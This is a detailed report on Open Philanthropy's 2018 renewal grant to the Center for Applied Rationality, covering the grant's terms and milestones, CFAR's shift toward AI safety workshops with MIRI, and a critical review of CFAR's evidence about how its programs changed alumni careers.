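# Open Philanthropy's 2018 Renewal Grant to the Center for Applied Rationality

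## The grant and the funder's stated reasons

In January 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $1,000,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning and decision techniques in multi-day workshops. The grant was for general support, which CFAR could spend on any part of its work, and it renewed a 2016 grant of about the same size. Open Philanthropy hoped the workshops would lead talented people into careers that do more good, and the only field it named was reducing potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

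### The organizations

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017, seven months before the CFAR renewal. It was then called the Open Philanthropy Project, later became Open Philanthropy, and announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025. It said in the announcement that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Part of that giving supports effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and the community around it.

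CFAR took its present name in 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Its standard introductory course, the mainline workshop, is open to people with no interest in AI. It teaches techniques such as goal factoring, which means identifying the aims behind an activity and looking for better ways to reach them, and double crux, in which two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer could change either person's mind. CFAR (2017) counted 275 new alumni that year, up from 167 in 2016. More recently, CFAR has run pilot workshops for about 25 paying participants at a time, with its cofounder Anna Salamon as executive director.

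The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, does alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. MIRI had only six research fellows in January 2017 and had close ties to CFAR. CFAR (2017) reported that most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop. At MIRI's request, CFAR also ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a training for prospective alignment researchers, in 2015 and 2016.

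### Terms and amounts

Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the 2018 grant is a three-paragraph web page, *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018). Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant and had also been the primary investigator in 2016, reviewed the page but did not write it. CFAR's staff also reviewed it before publication.

The grant was one of seven, totaling about $4.3 million, that Open Philanthropy recommended to CFAR between 2016 and 2022. The amounts below come from the list in Open Philanthropy's grants database, titled *Center for Applied Rationality*.

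| Award date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC, a summer program for high school students | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | General support, including $120,000 for EuroSPARC | $1,035,000 |
| May 2017 | European Summer Program on Rationality, the successor to EuroSPARC | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | General support | $1,000,000 |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
| February 2020 | General support | $375,000 |
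| 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 |

The renewal was $35,000 smaller than the 2016 grant. But $120,000 of the 2016 money was for a pilot of EuroSPARC, an eight-day program in Europe for mathematically gifted high school students, which left $915,000 for CFAR's workshops and organization. The renewal, which covered the same length of time, provided about 9 percent more than that for CFAR's own work.

Open Philanthropy labeled both the 2016 and 2018 grants general support, but it published a budget only for the 2016 grant. That budget included $720,000 over two years for organizational improvements, $100,000 for workshop scholarships, and $95,000 toward the pay of a new employee who would split their time between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics. CFAR described the 2016 money as "earmarked" in *Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*.

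SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a two-week course for exceptionally able students. Open Philanthropy hoped it would make some of them more aware of effective altruism. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) dates the $560,000 renewal for SPARC to the same month as the general grant. SPARC is legally part of CFAR but has its own funding and management, so the renewal did not add to CFAR's budget for adult workshops. CFAR also leaves SPARC out of its financial summaries.

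### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected of grantees, and that it had seen only limited improvement in two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 summer fellows program. It had the same reservation about that year's SPARC grant, because CFAR would manage the logistics worker the grant helped pay for (Open Philanthropy, *Center for Applied Rationality*, 2016).

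Open Philanthropy recommended the general grant despite CFAR's problems. It broadly shared CFAR's values and goals and believed CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people to causes the EA community favors, particularly AI risk. It also thought the problems were partly due to a lack of money. CFAR's winter 2015 fundraiser had gone badly and left it with very small reserves, and few other donors were likely to pay for accountants and operations staff on this scale.

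The evidence about careers was anecdotal at this point. Open Philanthropy cited three cases that it found plausible. One was the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity). Another was Wave, a startup that lowers the cost of sending money abroad, whose founder said CFAR had influenced its success. The third was MIRI's recruitment of researchers through the 2015 fellows program. After deciding on the CFAR grant, Open Philanthropy finished an evaluation of MIRI that left it with a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of additional researchers there, though it remained quite unsure.

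Renewal was to depend on organizational milestones, of which Open Philanthropy listed four:

- published metrics of CFAR's impact, especially of significant changes of plan among its alumni;
- better accounting and financial reports;
- quarterly updates for supporters, quarterly financial reports for the board, and annual reviews and plans on the website;
- better fundraising, for instance through an improved donor database, closer relationships with top donors and open houses.

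Open Philanthropy expected to renew its support if CFAR improved in these ways. It was also open to continuing its support if CFAR achieved something unforeseen.

CFAR wrote the underlying list of milestones, which was longer. *Metrics and Milestones* gives CFAR six months to produce timely financial reports, set up a working system of metrics and take better care of donors, and twelve months to publish the metrics, give every employee a clearly defined role and automate much of the handling of workshop participants. CFAR aimed to reach every milestone and expected to reach 80 percent of them. Without the grant, it expected to reach about 15 percent, because its executives would spend much of their time selling workshop seats.

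Open Philanthropy also listed questions to revisit. It would ask whether CFAR had documented changes of plan that were due to CFAR, how many there were, and which were the most significant. It would also ask whether the scholarship recipients would have attended without the scholarships, whether the summer fellows program had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether other groups working on AI risk reported staff or donors whom CFAR had influenced. The questions about AI reflected a concern that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought the field needed people with that experience and was highly uncertain how valuable recruits without it would be.

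### What Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018

Only the milestones reappear on the 2018 page. Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement", but did not name any that CFAR had met or missed. CFAR's forecast of 80 percent gives a rough idea of what "largely" might mean, but nothing indicates that Open Philanthropy used it as the pass mark.

CFAR's own publications make the verdict believable. In April, CFAR (2017) told its alumni that a part-time hire now allowed it to fully update its books every month, close to what the milestone on financial reports required. In its year-end newsletter, CFAR (2017) described an open house at its Berkeley office, and it published a retrospective on the year's programs. The metrics were late, since they were due in July 2017, twelve months after the award. CFAR had published case studies of individual alumni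 by then, but CFAR (2017) did not publish its impact report until mid-December, a few weeks before the renewal. Timelines Wiki found no annual review for 2016 either. These publications are CFAR's account of itself, and they have little bearing on the less visible milestones, such as clear staff roles and reports to the board.

Open Philanthropy did not publicly answer its questions about careers. The 2018 page has no count of plan changes, no information on the scholarship recipients, and no mention of hires at MIRI or elsewhere. The funder also did not revisit its worry about people without an AI background or its lowered estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI, although it had since made a three-year grant to MIRI in October 2017, as it noted in a later writeup. Beckstead may well have had answers, since CFAR had by then published claims about both plan changes and MIRI hires, but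 an outside reader cannot tell whether he accepted those claims. In August 2018 he gave CFAR another $174,021 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of individual donations that he managed. *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) refers readers to Open Philanthropy's writeups for his view of CFAR.

Open Philanthropy's stated purpose changed between 2016 and 2018. In 2016, its primary interest in the workshops was that they introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their ties to it. In 2018, it added the EA "way of thinking" and the result it hoped for, "people with outstanding potential pursuing more impactful career trajectories". Open Philanthropy wrote at the end of the page that it would judge CFAR "primarily in terms of whether it provides adequate evidence" that its programs had improved careers in this way.

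The test concerns evidence, so CFAR could change many careers and still fail by not documenting them. It also concerns causation, so a participant who goes on to work in alignment counts in CFAR's favor only to the extent that the programs helped bring this about. Judging that requires estimating what the person would have done without CFAR. Open Philanthropy did not define "adequate" or specify how many careers had to change, what method to use, or when the evidence was due.

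It is less clear how much AI safety counted in the test. The page has one sentence describing CFAR as "particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline" for work on AI risk, and a second pointing to Open Philanthropy's own reasons for supporting such work. Both repeat the 2016 page word for word, so they are poor evidence of how the funder regarded CFAR's December 2016 announcement that it would focus on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) places the grant within Open Philanthropy's efforts to grow the EA community. The funder singled out AI but did not make it a condition, and on the plainest reading of the test, a career at an EA charity would have counted as well as one in alignment research.

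### What the money meant to CFAR

The grant averaged $500,000 a year, about two-fifths of the roughly $1.2 million that CFAR budgeted for 2018 in its December 2017 appeal to donors. That budget included $640,000 for payroll, $380,000 for programs and $130,000 for office space and supplies.

CFAR expected to raise the $1.2 million from three sources: $740,000 in individual donations, around $60,000 in profit from mainline workshops, and an institutional grant of at least $400,000 that it had applied for. It did not name the institution. The size and timing fit Open Philanthropy's renewal, which followed a month later, but the match is an inference. CFAR was also seeking institutional money for the down payment on a permanent venue.

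The budget assumed that CFAR would get the venue. CFAR (2017) reported an income of around $1.5 million for the year and had spent almost $500,000 of it on renting event space, about as much as Open Philanthropy's grant would provide annually. Donations also affected which programs CFAR ran. It usually had to offer its special programs, including those on AI safety, for free to attract the participants it wanted, while mainline workshops made a profit. CFAR estimated that if the fundraiser left it $340,000 short, it would run about 11 special programs in 2018 instead of 24 and make up the difference with mainline workshops.

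In CFAR's *Fundraising and Leadership Updates* at the end of February 2018, executive director Pete Michaud reported $768,000 from individual donors, the renewal from Open Philanthropy "for this year and next", and $800,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for the down payment on the venue. He also announced that he was leaving the post. His successor, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, was a CFAR instructor who had been an early employee and manager at GiveWell. The change came within weeks of the renewal, which had followed two years of concern about CFAR's management.

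CFAR spent far more in 2018 than planned, mostly because of the venue. It took in about $2.2 million, half of it from BERI, and spent about $2.6 million. About 40 percent of that spending went to buying and renovating the property in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 equaled about a third of the rest. By August, Beckstead judged that money had become much less of a constraint for CFAR and the other groups he was funding, and he suggested that they use his additional grants to save their employees' time. But in an overview written at the end of 2019, CFAR said it was looking for new funders to avoid major cutbacks, because Open Philanthropy had decided to stop its general support after a last, smaller grant in 2020.

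## CFAR's turn toward AI safety

Thirteen months before the renewal, CFAR announced that it would make AI safety central to its work. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) wrote on the community blog LessWrong that CFAR wanted to improve how people think, alone and together, and would concentrate on the few people working on existential risk. CFAR's programs did move toward AI over the next three years, though not in the mix it had planned.

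### The December 2016 announcement

CFAR was connected with AI risk before it publicly adopted AI safety as its own aim in 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that MIRI wanted to hold research workshops and leave growing its community to CFAR as far as possible.

Salamon argued that poor collective reasoning was holding AI safety back more than a lack of supporters was. She wrote that making advanced AI safe is a research problem, and that "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." Persuading more people to adopt CFAR's current views would therefore not solve it, but helping people think better might. She offered no data for this claim. In a footnote, she explained that "we believe" described how CFAR would act, and that individual employees might disagree.

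CFAR would focus on three groups:

- people in AI and machine learning, from graduate students to project managers, who cared about the problem and wanted to think better;
- students and others in the EA movement who were looking for careers that would do the most good;
- "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking happens, even on a subject as confusing as AI safety.

Salamon promised that CFAR would teach these people general thinking skills and would not promote its own opinions about AI strategy. She called this "Brier boosting", in contrast to "signal boosting". The name refers to the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. One commenter pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so nobody should want to boost them. Salamon told another commenter that the name was only a pun.

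Her argument does not fit well with the test Open Philanthropy set in 2018. Salamon considered better reasoning scarcer than additional workers, and a count of people who moved into AI safety careers gives little evidence of whether they reason better.

CFAR also put a new mission statement on its website, which promised to train "a small number of people" who were unusually well placed to help the world. In the comments on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, readers complained about jargon such as "original seeing". One asked whether CFAR had evidence that its participants were better placed to help than equally intelligent people elsewhere in the developed world.

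### Objections and replies

Some readers expected the new focus to drive skeptics away. One commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, who had enjoyed a workshop that May, wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI. They doubted much of MIRI's work on AI and did not want their friends to associate them with it.

People who already cared about AI safety raised the same concern with Salamon, and she answered them on December 12 in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (Salamon, 2016). She promised that CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, including information that might lead them to conclusions CFAR thought wrong. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and let their own values and arguments develop. It would also avoid any method that would work less well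 if participants understood it. But she said CFAR was too small to give equal attention to every use of rationality or every kind of participant.

The number of new alumni rose by about two-thirds in 2017, although CFAR filled only five of the six workshops it tried to run in a row. These totals cannot show how many skeptics stayed away, or whether people already interested in AI took their places.

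A lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first courses, in 2011, made a more fundamental objection in the comments on the second post. If CFAR officially treated AI risk as the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialized mainly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that conclusion. They would also miss techniques that only people with other interests would invent. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to spend half its effort on seminars for AI researchers, but thought that going from half to all would increase AI risk because CFAR would lose those techniques. Salamon's promises do not fully meet this objection, because they concern how CFAR would treat its participants and not what its staff would learn to teach.

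The lawyer also argued that progress on AI risk is very hard to measure. Global average temperature can be measured, and a group working against nuclear proliferation can count the warheads it has secured, but CFAR would have no comparable way to tell whether a new thinking technique was helping. Other commenters, rather than Salamon, responded to the lawyer's objections. One argued that people can plan together more easily when each knows that the others are committed to AI safety, a benefit that counting seminars would miss. CFAR's staff were also defended in the discussion for working on AI risk despite the lack of obvious feedback, on the grounds that the problem was important enough.

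The lawyer and another commenter said they would stop or probably stop donating. A third reader liked the change and intended to keep giving.

A commenter on the first post proposed having two organizations. CFAR would keep its name and continue to work on rationality in general, while a new group worked on reasoning about AI. Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell in a similar way. The commenter worried that a CFAR devoted to AI safety would put more pressure on people to accept that the cause was important instead of thinking it through for themselves. Salamon guessed that there was too little money and staff to run a good independent rationality organization in CFAR's place. She mentioned Convergence, a small spinoff that Julia Galef was about to launch under CFAR's auspices to help people in EA, technology and academia work through disagreements. It would take no position on AI.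 The commenter replied that there would be enough money and staff for two organizations within a few years. Salamon accepted a related criticism about framing and deleted a note from her post that had described CFAR's aim as "explicitly AI Safety".

Salamon also admitted that CFAR had not always been clear with its own staff about its purpose. In a footnote to the second post, she wrote that Galef and another colleague, Val, had joined in 2012 "with the intention to create a cause-neutral rationality organization". She said she had "goofed this up" through poor planning rather than deception, and expected to do better with a simpler mission. One of CFAR's early leaders later recalled that AI safety had largely disappeared from the official program after the first courses in 2012, but had remained a substantial personal motive and had influenced whom CFAR admitted. The 2016 announcement therefore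 made an existing aim more visible, as well as changing CFAR's priorities.

### The plan for 2018

By December 2017, a month before the renewal, CFAR had planned programs around its new mission. Its appeal to donors set out its 2018 budget and listed the programs it would ideally run that year.

| Program | Number planned |
|---|---|
| Mainline workshops | 2 |
| AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP), the successor to the MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 1 |
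| Workshops on AI safety strategy | 7 |
| Advanced workshops for alumni | 9 |
| Workshops on modeling existential risk, or similar | 3 |
| Alumni reunion | 1 |
| Instructor training, in four linked weekends | 1 |
| Pilot programs | 3 |

Eleven of these 27 programs were about AI or existential risk, but only AISFP would prepare people to do technical alignment research. The seven strategy workshops were for people who wanted to help with AI safety in other ways. A reader of *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* had earlier asked about sending people who would work in policy or management, and was told that CFAR would love to train them.

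Mainline workshops had made up about 80 percent of programs, but CFAR would now run only two all year. It estimated that special programs, such as AISFP, had 3.3 times the impact of mainline workshops. It also expected to train 33 percent more newcomers than in 2017. Michaud considered whether the seventh strategy workshop of the year would attract weaker candidates than the first. He guessed that CFAR would get better at running the workshops and that this would make up for any decline.

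### What CFAR ran in 2018 and 2019

In February 2018, a month after the renewal, CFAR and MIRI began AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops that was not on the list. They went on to hold about nine a year. AIRCS took up more of CFAR's staff time than any other program, and CFAR (2019) reported that its share since the launch was roughly a third. AIRCS and the summer fellows program together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over the two years. Mainline workshops, alumni reunions and alumni workshops unrelated to AI accounted for about 30 percent.

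The number of workshop-days stayed roughly constant from 2017 to 2019, so CFAR shifted its effort between programs without offering much more training overall. It did not mention any strategy workshops in its report on the two years, and may have run few or none. CFAR planned in numbers of programs but reported in time, so the two can't be compared exactly. However, it had intended to work mostly with its alumni and with people outside technical research, and it instead devoted about half its workshops to recruiting and training technical researchers.

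CFAR did not explain the change in its report, but money may have been part of the reason, since MIRI paid AIRCS's direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it.

AIRCS was mainly for programmers but also accepted mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills. A typical workshop had about 15 participants, compared with 23 at a mainline workshop, which left more time for individual conversations. Roughly half the curriculum covered rationality and half covered the alignment problem. Participants discussed whether AI posed a serious risk, how they would try to align a superintelligence, and how to keep their judgment when the stakes seemed enormous. Many came to several workshops months apart, returning to their jobs or studies in between.

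CFAR said the workshops were designed mainly to benefit MIRI's research but also covered other approaches. One was Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person solves problems with the help of AI systems, developers train a new system to imitate the result, and the process repeats with the new system as the helper.

Recruitment could make the atmosphere uncomfortable. *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* describes a conversation around a fire on the last night, in which a recruiter talked about how hard it was to find good people. The participant who wrote the account had come hoping for a job at MIRI and was still waiting for an answer. This participant had also said openly during the workshop that AI seemed less risky than the staff believed, and a MIRI employee had replied that such questions showed a failure to understand the risks. Critics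 had warned about this kind of pressure in 2016, though one account cannot show how common it was.

CFAR kept its mainline workshops partly because it needed the income, as Salamon had explained in 2016. She also thought that an independent community of people with varied interests made the study of rationality better and more honest. When people in EA asked in 2019 why CFAR did not run only AI safety workshops, a staff member answered that without mainline workshops it would be like "a table without enough legs". The staff member explained that CFAR was teaching unusual mental techniques and wanted to try them on thoughtful people who would say what helped and what did harm. Techniques tested only on alignment researchers might work only for alignment. The lawyer had made much the same argument three years earlier.

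CFAR also put more effort into Europe, where it held 23 percent of its workshop-days in 2018 and 2019. These included three mainline workshops in the Czech Republic, where the local EA association did much of the organizing, and a workshop in Oxford at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk.

### CFAR as a route into MIRI

CFAR acknowledged in 2019 that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and advised donors who placed a low value on MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. This mattered for Open Philanthropy because it had lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI.

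In an October 2021 dispute on LessWrong about CFAR's relationship with MIRI, Duncan Sabien, who had worked at each for about three years, complained that people treated them as one organization. He agreed that they had common origins, neighboring offices and some of the same staff, and that CFAR had run programs on MIRI's behalf. But he said they had very different cultures and daily work, and did not follow a single plan. Another commenter suggested that CFAR had become about 60 percent a "hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, apart from an unclear period during the pandemic, but no longer was.

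A reader asked how both could be right. Sabien answered that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort did not go into finding people for MIRI, although it ran the summer fellows program and looked out for promising candidates at its other workshops. He said AIRCS then began as a more or less independent project and grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Sabien left CFAR in October 2018, so he knew less about this later period firsthand, and he invited people who had stayed to correct him.

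The two accounts are compatible, since Sabien was mainly describing the organizations' cultures and Salamon was describing CFAR's purpose. Salamon's answer roughly agrees with the 2019 report, in which about half of CFAR's workshop output went to technical recruitment and training. By 2021 MIRI had ended the research programs it had needed to hire for. Salamon said this was the main reason, besides the pandemic, that CFAR had not resumed AIRCS. She was interested in running similar workshops with other groups if they could provide researchers or help with the cost.

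## What former participants said about their careers

When Open Philanthropy renewed its grant, nearly all the public evidence about former participants' careers came from CFAR, which had asked them what had changed for them. CFAR published case studies of alumni working on existential risk in January 2017, and that December it reported on a survey of all its alumni and on 22 interviews. These reports are directly relevant to Open Philanthropy's test of career evidence.

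### The alumni survey

CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and sent out a new version, with more questions that called for written answers, in June 2017. It asked whether they thought their positive impact on the world had grown because of CFAR. Those who said yes explained what they were doing differently and how CFAR had contributed. CFAR's staff then read the answers and judged each person on three criteria:

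- the person's current path was high-impact;
- it was substantially better than their old path;
- CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

Anyone who met all three had what CFAR called an "increase in expected impact" (IEI). A path that was only promising could qualify if the person was taking concrete steps. Donors had to give at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give at least 5 percent of their income, and CFAR had to believe they would have given at least $5,000 less without CFAR. CFAR also added a few people after talking with them.

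The Center for Applied Rationality found 159 IEIs among the 894 alumni it had in June 2017, or about 18 percent, and sorted them by their main type of work.

| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donations to EA organizations or causes | 32 |
| On a path to a technical AI safety career | 28 |
| On a path to other EA work | 27 |
| EA and AI organizations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading or helping to run local groups and events | 17 |
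| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or its summer programs for students | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The 28 people on a path to technical AI safety did not yet have a job in the field or a record of relevant work. There were almost twice as many of them as people who had worked at or with MIRI. Another 19 people were at other organizations, but CFAR's examples of these included GiveWell and Open Philanthropy itself as well as the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, so the survey doesn't include a total for working alignment researchers. The 13 people who had joined CFAR or its student programs are somewhat circular evidence, because their work is valuable only if those programs are.

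About half of the alumni did not fill out the survey. If nearly all the IEIs came from those who did, the share among respondents was about 36 percent, twice the headline figure. CFAR counted roughly another quarter of respondents as having no IEI only because they had written too little for it to decide. More than 159 alumni may well have met CFAR's criteria, but that does not make the criteria a good measure of CFAR's effect.

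People with an IEI tended to be close to CFAR and its community. Thirty-five percent of them had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7 percent of other respondents. They were also about four times as likely to say they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR. Among people whom CFAR had noted as involved in the EA or rationality community before their first program, 32 percent had an IEI, compared with 14 percent of everyone else. CFAR warned that these links might not be causal, since people who were already excited about EA might attend more events and also end up in more valuable careers.

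### The interviews

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews, mostly about what they would have done without CFAR. It looked for people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whose careers it had plausibly influenced, and left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. It completed 22 profiles. Two people declined or did not reply, and five others were dropped because CFAR seemed to have had little effect on their paths.

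CFAR was honest to drop those five, but doing so also raises doubts about the survey. CFAR had picked people partly because its influence on them seemed plausible, and it changed its mind about almost one in five of those who did not decline. It did not say whether it had counted the five as IEIs. Most of the 159 never had such an interview, and CFAR might have dropped some of them too if they had.

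The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. CFAR liked this wording because people who wanted to sound positive would tend to describe the good work they would have done anyway, instead of crediting the workshop. Interviewers also asked about other influences and pressed for specifics, such as which conversation at a workshop made a difference. Each person checked their two-page profile for accuracy. CFAR's staff then considered how valuable the person's work was, how easily someone else could have done it, and how much credit CFAR deserved. They concluded that for 13 of the 22, the increase in expected impact was worth at least as much as a new hire at an EA organization.

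CFAR included 12 of the 22 former participants for their impact on AI safety, nine of them for technical work, and the other ten for their impact on the EA community. It included just over half of the 22 mainly for work it expected them to do in the future.

All 12 of the AI safety people knew about AI risk before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Some had done research with MIRI. CFAR had also recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. These results could mean that CFAR mainly selected people who were going to work on AI safety anyway, but they fit about as well with CFAR being good at helping people act on an interest they already had.

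CFAR's example of the second possibility was Benya Fallenstein, who had collaborated with MIRI before attending a workshop in July 2013. MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but she was very hesitant and found it hard to say why. Shortly after the workshop, a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her work out why leaving her PhD program felt so bad. She realized that the problems were fixable and became MIRI's first major research hire after it decided to focus on technical work. CFAR could have had a large effect on her career even though she was already interested in AI. But it had no comparison group of similar people who never attended, so it could not tell how common such effects on careers were.

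### Three researchers who joined MIRI

In CFAR's January 2017 case studies, some alumni estimated how much difference the programs had made to them. Three of these alumni joined MIRI as researchers in 2015.

Patrick LaVictoire attended a workshop in 2012, when he was deciding between an academic career and a job as a data scientist. The techniques he learned helped him choose Silicon Valley, so the workshop first led him into industry, not alignment research. But it also strengthened his connections with people around MIRI. He later attended MIRI's own workshops, co-wrote a paper and eventually took a job there. He guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60 percent, though he did not expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions. Given that he did join, these figures imply roughly an even chance that he would have done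 so without CFAR.

Jessica Taylor was already part of the Bay Area rationality community when she attended a workshop in January 2015, and her default plan was to do machine learning research at Google. She spent much of the workshop on her career choice, using goal factoring and talking it through with participants and staff, and she joined MIRI that August. She thought she would probably have ended up there eventually, but later, and put the chance that she never would have at between 10 and 50 percent. She also estimated that what she had gained from CFAR, including its alumni events and network, made her 15 to 20 percent more productive.

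Taylor later criticized both organizations in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote that MIRI had become so secretive that it told researchers not to ask each other about their projects, and that CFAR had seemed "pretty corrupt" to her in 2017. But she said she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

Scott Garrabrant was a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems when he attended the 2015 summer fellows program. He had a year of study left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics. The program persuaded him to commit to MIRI and finish early. He completed his PhD in five months and started at MIRI in December. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the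 postdoc. The extra months at MIRI may have been valuable, since he was primarily responsible for its work on logical induction, which its executive director, Nate Soares, considered its most important result in five years.

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that CFAR added roughly one researcher out of three and led some to start earlier. The IEI count gives the same weight to someone whose entry into the field CFAR probably only sped up as to someone who would never have entered without it.

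The effect on MIRI also depends on whether it could have hired someone else. Soares believed that if one of its researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team between 2013 and 2016 instead of hiring someone else. He also estimated that the personal effectiveness its staff had gained through CFAR accounted for 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output. These are an employer's guesses, and CFAR had chosen to profile people who were doing work it valued. The cases make it believable that CFAR changed some careers, but they can't show how often it did.

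### The claim that AI programs had 3.3 times the impact

CFAR used the survey to compare its programs, and the result became the main argument for its 2018 plans. It first rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10, a scale it borrowed from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. CFAR found this only a little helpful, because the real differences seemed larger than the scale allowed. For example, a person who founds and runs a nonprofit may have far more than a hundred times the impact of someone who gives it $5,000.

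CFAR then compared mainline workshops with three AI-focused programs: the summer fellows program, the strategy workshops and a 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers. Some people had attended several programs, and CFAR could not easily tell which one had influenced their careers, so it did the calculation twice.

CFAR compared the impact of its AI-focused programs and mainline workshops in two ways. It first gave every program a person had attended full credit for that person's score, so someone with a score of 5 who attended a mainline workshop and then the summer fellows program would add 5 to both. By this method, each attendance at an AI-focused program was associated with 3.7 times as much impact as an attendance at a mainline workshop. CFAR then credited only the first program each person attended, so the same person would add 5 to the mainline workshop and nothing to the fellows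 program. This gave a ratio of 2.9. CFAR averaged the two ratios to get 3.3.

Both methods divide credit among CFAR's programs without testing whether CFAR deserves it. The AI-focused programs attracted people already interested in AI, and CFAR gave its highest average scores to people working at MIRI or at EA and AI organizations. A program could therefore score well just by admitting people already headed for such jobs. The interviews offer a little independent support. Four of the nine people in technical AI safety had been influenced most by an AI-focused program, although only about one in nine of CFAR's programs focused on AI. But nine people is a very small sample, and CFAR had selected them for their success.

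In its December 2017 appeal to donors, CFAR used the multiplier to predict its impact in 2018. It counted the impact of a mainline workshop as 1 and that of a special program as 3.3. About 20 percent of its programs had been special, which gave an average of 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 3.3 = 1.46. It wanted to raise the share to 89 percent, for which it calculated an average of 3.02, or 2.07 times as much impact per workshop. CFAR also expected 33 percent more participants, so its predicted impact was 2.07 × 1.33 = 2.75 times as large.

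The plan would thus have produced 2.75 times the impact of 2017, or 175 percent more. In its appeal, CFAR promised donors "275% more impact than we achieved last year". It had mistaken a multiple for an increase, although it also wrote, correctly, that its impact would grow "almost threefold".

A more serious weakness is that CFAR applied the 3.3 multiplier to programs it had not measured. The 89 percent corresponds to 24 of the 27 programs on its ideal schedule, and only 11 of those were about AI or existential risk. CFAR admitted in a footnote that it had mixed proven programs with unproven ones and that lowering the multiplier for the unproven ones to 3 made almost no difference, but the 3 was also a guess.

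The projection changes considerably if the 3.3 multiplier applies only to programs about AI or existential risk. These made up about one in nine of CFAR's past programs and 11 of the 27 it planned. The average impact of a program would then rise by a factor of about 1.5, and with 33 percent more participants, CFAR's total impact would roughly double. This estimate still assumes that the multiplier reflects what the programs did for people and not whom they admitted.

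### Problems with the evidence

CFAR had an earlier study with a stronger design, but it did not measure career changes, so it might have recorded a move from a software job to alignment research only as a drop in income. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys compared the answers people gave shortly before a workshop with those they gave about a year later. Of the 196 people he asked to take the second survey, 135 (69 percent) did. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Satisfaction with work, school or career rose by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest improvement, while income and hours worked did not change. Keys wrote that participants' impact on the world was "not a focus" of the study.

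The IEI survey asked about careers, but critics in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that respondents had to recall what they were doing before the workshop and then construct a story about how it had changed them. CFAR had also invented the measure, so nobody could use it to compare the workshops with other programs. The opening post suggested standard personality and reasoning tests instead. Keys replied that CFAR still collected some measures of this kind, mainly to check that the workshops were doing something, but had left them out of the 2017 report because they were less informative about alumni's impact on the world. That is a reasonable answer, since a rise in conscientiousness would not show whether anyone had changed careers, but it does not solve the problem of relying on memory.

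A reader of CFAR's 2017 retrospective noticed that the impact report did not list the unreliability of self-reports as a limitation. People who enjoyed a workshop, made friends there and perhaps moved to Berkeley have reasons to remember it as important. The counterfactual questions in the interviews probably reduced this bias, but most survey respondents were never interviewed.

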